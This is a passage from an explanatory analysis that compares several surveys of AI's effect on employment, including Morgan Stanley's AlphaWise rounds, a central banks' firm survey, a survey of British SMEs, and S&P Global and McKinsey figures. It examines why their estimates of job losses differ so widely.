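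The second round strengthens the evidence that British companies fared worse than German ones. The gap was four points in the first round, which was within the margin of error, and seven points in the second. The average gap is 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about ±3.7 points if each country supplied a fifth of the interviews in both rounds.

Britain probably didn't have the worst result in the second round. If the five countries counted equally, the United States, Japan and Australia must have averaged a net loss of about 6.7% for the overall loss to reach 5%. At least one of them would then have done worse than Britain, unless rounding makes their average loss look larger than it was. This fits the bank's description of the UK as "among the most impacted". Another American gain is also unlikely, because if US companies had gained 2% again, those in Japan and Australia would have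 had to lose 11% on average.

The bank's European strategists suggest that AI has spread faster in Britain and that companies there focus more on productivity. In the second round, British companies did report the highest productivity gain, 10.3%. In the first round, however, Fletcher said European gains were slightly below the average, even though Britain had the largest job loss.

### The central banks' survey

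*Firm Data on AI*, by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and 12 co-authors, covers four of Morgan Stanley's five countries, all but Japan. The researchers asked nearly 6,000 executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, starting just after the first round's interviews. The executives came from four existing panels, whose members answer surveys regularly.

| Country | Who runs the panel | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on jobs, past 3 years | Average effect on jobs, past 3 years | Expected effect, next 3 years |
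|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 78% | 89% | −0.09% | −1.19% |
| United Kingdom | Bank of England | 71% | 89% | −0.14% | −1.36% |
| Germany | Bundesbank | 65% | 95% | +0.07% | −0.06% |
| Australia | Macquarie University | 59% | 81% | +0.32% | +0.05% |
| All four | | 69% | Over 90% | 0.00% | −0.68% |

Much of how these panels recruit their members is public. In Britain, a team at the University of Nottingham telephones a random sample of firms with at least ten employees, confirms who the executive is and then moves them to an online panel. Of the respondents in that panel, 64% are finance chiefs and 14% are chief executives. The Atlanta Fed also recruits by telephone. The Bundesbank draws its sample from Germany's business register.

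The researchers also checked the panels against outside data. Sales and employment growth in the American and British panels have risen and fallen with official statistics for about a decade. The charts of this make the match look a little closer than it was, because the researchers rescaled the survey figures to the average and spread of the official ones. For the same reason, the charts can't show whether the levels were right. In a separate check of levels, the staff numbers that British firms gave in the survey closely matched those in their company accounts.

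Executives were asked how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". They chose one of five answers: an increase of more than 5%, a smaller increase, no impact, a smaller decrease, or a decrease of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted the large changes as 7.5% and the small ones as 2.5%.

Executives expected AI to affect staffing more over the next three years. About 18% predicted a small AI-related cut in staff and 8% a large one, while 63% still predicted no effect. The average expected cut of 0.7% would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The Bank of England asked some of the British firms that expected cuts how they would make them, and the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Like Morgan Stanley's first round, this suggests that companies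 shrink largely by not recruiting.

British companies had the worst result for job changes so far in both surveys, but the other countries rank differently. American companies had the best result in Morgan Stanley's first round and the second worst in the central banks' survey. Australian companies reported a 4% job loss in Morgan Stanley's survey and a small gain in the central banks' survey.

### Does selection explain the gap?

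Morgan Stanley interviewed only companies that used AI, whereas the other panels include firms that don't. Suppose every AI-using firm lost 4% of its jobs and every other firm lost none:

*69% × 4% = 2.8%*

Surveying only companies that use AI therefore explains just 1.2 percentage points of the gap between Morgan Stanley's 4% job loss and the central banks' zero. The American, British and German panels weight firms by their number of employees, so the 69% figure for AI use is closer to a share of jobs than a share of companies, as this calculation requires. The mismatch is larger than these figures suggest, because the central banks' zero covers three years and Morgan Stanley's 4% covers only one.

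For Britain, the same calculation gives a loss of 5.7%, compared with the 0.14% that executives reported. Morgan Stanley's requirement that firms had used AI for at least a year explains little of the gap. In the Bank of England's panel, 61% of firms were already using AI between February and April 2025, and an 8% loss at those firms alone would come to 4.9% of all jobs.

Counting every large cut as 7.5% could hide some very large losses, but not enough to produce an average loss of 5.7%. Only 11% of British firms reported any effect on jobs, up or down, so all of them would have had to cut jobs, and by more than half their workforce on average.

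The two surveys could still be consistent if Morgan Stanley reached only companies that had reorganised around AI. Those companies would have to employ fewer than 2% of the workers in the panel's firms for their 8% loss to average out at 0.14% across Britain, assuming AI had no net effect on jobs elsewhere. That is possible, but the 8% would then apply only to a rare type of company.

### Other differences between the surveys

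The central banks' survey covers the whole economy, but the British results by industry don't suggest that its average hides heavy losses in Morgan Stanley's five sectors. Over three years, executives put AI's effect on jobs at −0.4% in transport and storage, −0.1% in wholesale and retail, −0.1% in manufacturing, about zero in health and +0.1% in real estate. These categories are broader than Morgan Stanley's, so the manufacturing figure could hide a bad result for carmakers, but that wouldn't explain the other four sectors. The effects were also small in the industries closest to those in the second round: −0.2% in information and communications, −0.2% in professional and scientific work, and about zero in finance.

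Most of Morgan Stanley's companies had used AI for more than two years, so they may have had more time to cut jobs than firms in the other panels, some of which had only just started. But if few British firms gave up AI during 2025, more than four-fifths of those using it at the end of the year had already been using it in the spring. Recent adopters would then be too few to obscure a large job loss among the rest.

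How deeply companies used AI probably matters more. *Firm Data on AI* counts a firm as a user if it has any of several technologies, from text generation to robots. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. Without Morgan Stanley's definition of use, nobody can compare the two groups of companies properly.

**Question wording.** Executives could tell the central banks with one click that AI had changed nothing at their firm. To give AlphaWise the same answer, they would apparently have had to put 100% under "no change", where Morgan Stanley's respondents put 15% on average. AlphaWise also listed six ways that AI might have affected jobs, counting "other". Such a list encourages people to think of examples of each, including some that had little to do with AI.

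The short question, by contrast, can miss small effects. An executive who thinks AI eliminated two jobs out of 800 may well choose "no impact". If many executives answered this way, the question could miss an effect of a few tenths of a percent, but not one of 4%.

The central banks' panels recruit executives to answer general questions about their business, including some about AI. AlphaWise's second round recruited executives with detailed knowledge of AI strategy. Such executives know more about the technology, but they may also have championed it, and they are more likely to work at companies with a substantial AI strategy. If AlphaWise recruited such executives for the first round too, its sample would have favoured companies where AI had changed a great deal.

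The productivity figures also suggest that wording and sampling help explain why the surveys differ. Executives in the central banks' survey put AI's effect on sales per employee at 0.29% over three years, and 89% reported no effect. Morgan Stanley's first-round average was 11.5% in one year, about 40 times as much. A cause specific to jobs, such as Britain's payroll tax, can't explain the productivity gap, but a difference in who answered or how the researchers asked could explain the gaps in both jobs and productivity.

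AlphaWise could separate the two by asking its own respondents the central banks' question. If nine in ten then chose "no impact", the wording of the original questionnaire would probably explain the difference. *Firm Data on AI* planned its next round for May to July 2026, shortly after Morgan Stanley's April interviews, with four more countries.

### Small British firms

A third survey shows how much the depth of a firm's AI use could matter. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026) analysed answers that 672 members of the British Chambers of Commerce gave in January and February 2026. Most of these firms had between one and 250 employees. Like Morgan Stanley, the researchers asked about the previous 12 months, but they also asked what kind of AI each firm used.

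Just over half of the firms used AI. Most of these had only generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and about 3% of them reported that AI had reduced their staff. Another 65 firms, about a tenth of the sample, had "bespoke" AI adapted to their own operations, such as cameras that check product quality. About a fifth of these reported a reduction. Bespoke users were less than a fifth of all AI users but, on these rounded shares, more than half of the firms reporting a reduction.

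If Morgan Stanley's sample consisted mainly of companies with bespoke systems, it should show far more job losses than a survey of all AI users. But even the British bespoke users had an average loss well below 8%. A fifth of firms would have to shrink by 40% each to produce that average, but those that reported a reduction generally called it slight. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because small companies also did better than large ones in Morgan Stanley's survey.

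Bharier and colleagues warn that bespoke AI may not have caused the reductions, because a firm that already planned to cut staff might buy a bespoke system as part of that plan. The results are unweighted and describe the firms that answered rather than all small British businesses, though adjusting for sector and region made little difference to the main patterns.

About 3.5% of the AI users said that AI did at least as many of their tasks as people did. None of these firms had reduced its staff over the year, and they tended to be small firms that expected to grow. With only a dozen or so of them in the sample, this is tentative evidence that deeper AI use doesn't always mean fewer jobs. Among AI users, 14% of firms planning AI training expected to reduce staff because of AI, compared with 4% of those without such plans.

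### Surveys that count companies

Some other published figures measure something different from Morgan Stanley's, although they look comparable. S&P Global's worldwide survey of businesses measured the effect of AI on employment as a net balance, which is the percentage of businesses that increased their workforce because of AI minus the percentage that reduced it. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report that this balance was −5 points over 12 months, and −6 for the UK. Morgan Stanley's second round happened to produce the same two numbers.

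A net balance can't be converted into a percentage of jobs without knowing the size of the changes. Suppose 12 companies out of 100 cut jobs because of AI, seven add jobs and 81 do neither. The net balance is −5 whether the 12 companies each lose one employee or half their staff. If all 100 companies are the same size, and the 12 shrink by 2% while the seven grow by 10%, total employment rises by almost 0.5% despite the negative balance.

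S&P Global's survey is still useful for comparing groups and tracking direction. Its previous report had described AI's effect on employment as neutral to slightly positive, so the newer result was worse. Germany's balance was −2 and Japan's was roughly neutral, whereas Japanese companies had the second-largest loss in Morgan Stanley's first round. Large companies had a balance of −8 for the past year and an expected balance of −13 for the next, while small companies had an expected balance of +3. That agrees with Morgan Stanley's finding that the smallest companies gained jobs, but S&P Global's size groups are too broad to test the strange 15% loss at companies with 501 to 1,000 employees.

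McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* also counts organisations. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Even so, 39% expected a reduction over the following year. The gap between what respondents expected in 2025 and what they reported in 2026 is a reason to be careful with executives' forecasts, including the 0.7% cut that the central banks' respondents expect.

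An official British survey, the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, found even fewer cuts. In that survey, 4% of AI-using firms reported reductions, according to *Generative AI* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

None of these sources gives a percentage of jobs lost, but they can show what a 4% average loss would require. The table assumes that every company counts equally and that none added jobs because of AI. If some did add jobs, the others would have to cut more to reach that average.

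| Group | Share reporting AI-related cuts | Average cut needed at those companies for a 4% loss overall |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke AI users, Bharier and colleagues | About 20% | 20% |
| McKinsey's 2026 respondents | 14% | 29% |
| AI-using firms, Bank Underground | 4% | 100% |
| Generic AI users, Bharier and colleagues | About 3% | Impossible |

The surveys differ mainly in how many companies reported effects from AI. In Morgan Stanley's first round, about 95% of companies reported a productivity gain from AI, and the average company said most of its positions had changed in some way. In the other surveys, most companies reported little or no effect on staff numbers. An average job cut of 4% is much easier to reach if nearly every company is cutting some jobs than if only one in seven is.

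### The bank's own economists

Morgan Stanley's economists also study this question without asking executives. Gapen and colleagues sorted American occupations into three groups by exposure to AI, then compared unemployment in each group with the level the state of the economy would normally produce. Unemployment in the most exposed group was about 0.3 percentage points higher than expected. They put the effect on the national unemployment rate at no more than about 0.1 points, or roughly 170,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million.

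The effect was easier to see among workers aged 22 to 27. Between 2023 and 2025, their unemployment rate rose from 2.6% to 3.6% in highly exposed occupations and from 7.5% to 7.7% in the least exposed ones. However, *AI and Jobs* (2026), Morgan Stanley's public article on this research, says the evidence for young workers is weaker when the economists use the bank's own measures of automation instead.

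The article, published on 14 April, doesn't contain the 0.1-point estimate. Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026) had reported it a week earlier, adding that Goldman Sachs economists had also arrived at 0.1 points. The estimate also appears in a copy of the Morgan Stanley economists' May presentation on an unofficial website. By August, Morgan Stanley had raised its estimate to 0.15 points, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Starting To Push Young Workers Out Of The Job Market* (2026), which cites MarketWatch.

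A 4% net loss at companies that use AI wouldn't necessarily contradict such a small effect. Only people who are out of work and looking for it count as unemployed, so an unfilled post raises unemployment only if someone stays unemployed as a result. Suppose companies like those in the survey employ a tenth of all workers and lose 4% of their jobs. That is 0.4% of all jobs, and if three in four of the people affected find other work, unemployment rises by about 0.1 percentage points. The US results are even easier to reconcile with a small effect, because American companies in the first round reported a net gain.

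The economists' explanation for rising productivity is harder to reconcile with the survey. In May they found that output per employee had grown fastest in industries with high AI exposure because those industries produced more while employment stagnated, not because they had replaced workers. The executives Morgan Stanley surveyed reported higher productivity alongside shrinking staff, though again not in the United States.

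By November the economists' assessment had begun to change. The bank doesn't appear to have published its new analysis, but Sina's *AI是引擎还是杀手* (2026), a Chinese news story, describes it in some detail. In the second quarter of 2026, American output per employee was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, and 12 industries with high AI exposure contributed 2.0 percentage points of that increase. Employment in these industries had started to fall, which added a little to their productivity. The economists still called the displacement of workers a micro rather than a macro phenomenon and considered output growth far more important.

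The economists also examined which industries were shrinking. Data processing and software companies were cutting staff faster while producing more, and lenders were also cutting staff faster. The economists thought AI was probably involved in both cases. They thought the declines in private education and company management more likely had other causes, such as tighter federal regulation and a shrinking young population.

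Morgan Stanley's second round included both software and banking, so this evidence is the best outside support so far for the direction of its result. The evidence comes from industry statistics rather than executives' opinions, although the economists still had to judge whether AI was the cause. It can't confirm the size of the 5% loss because it covers only the United States, and the bank's second-round figure for American companies isn't public.
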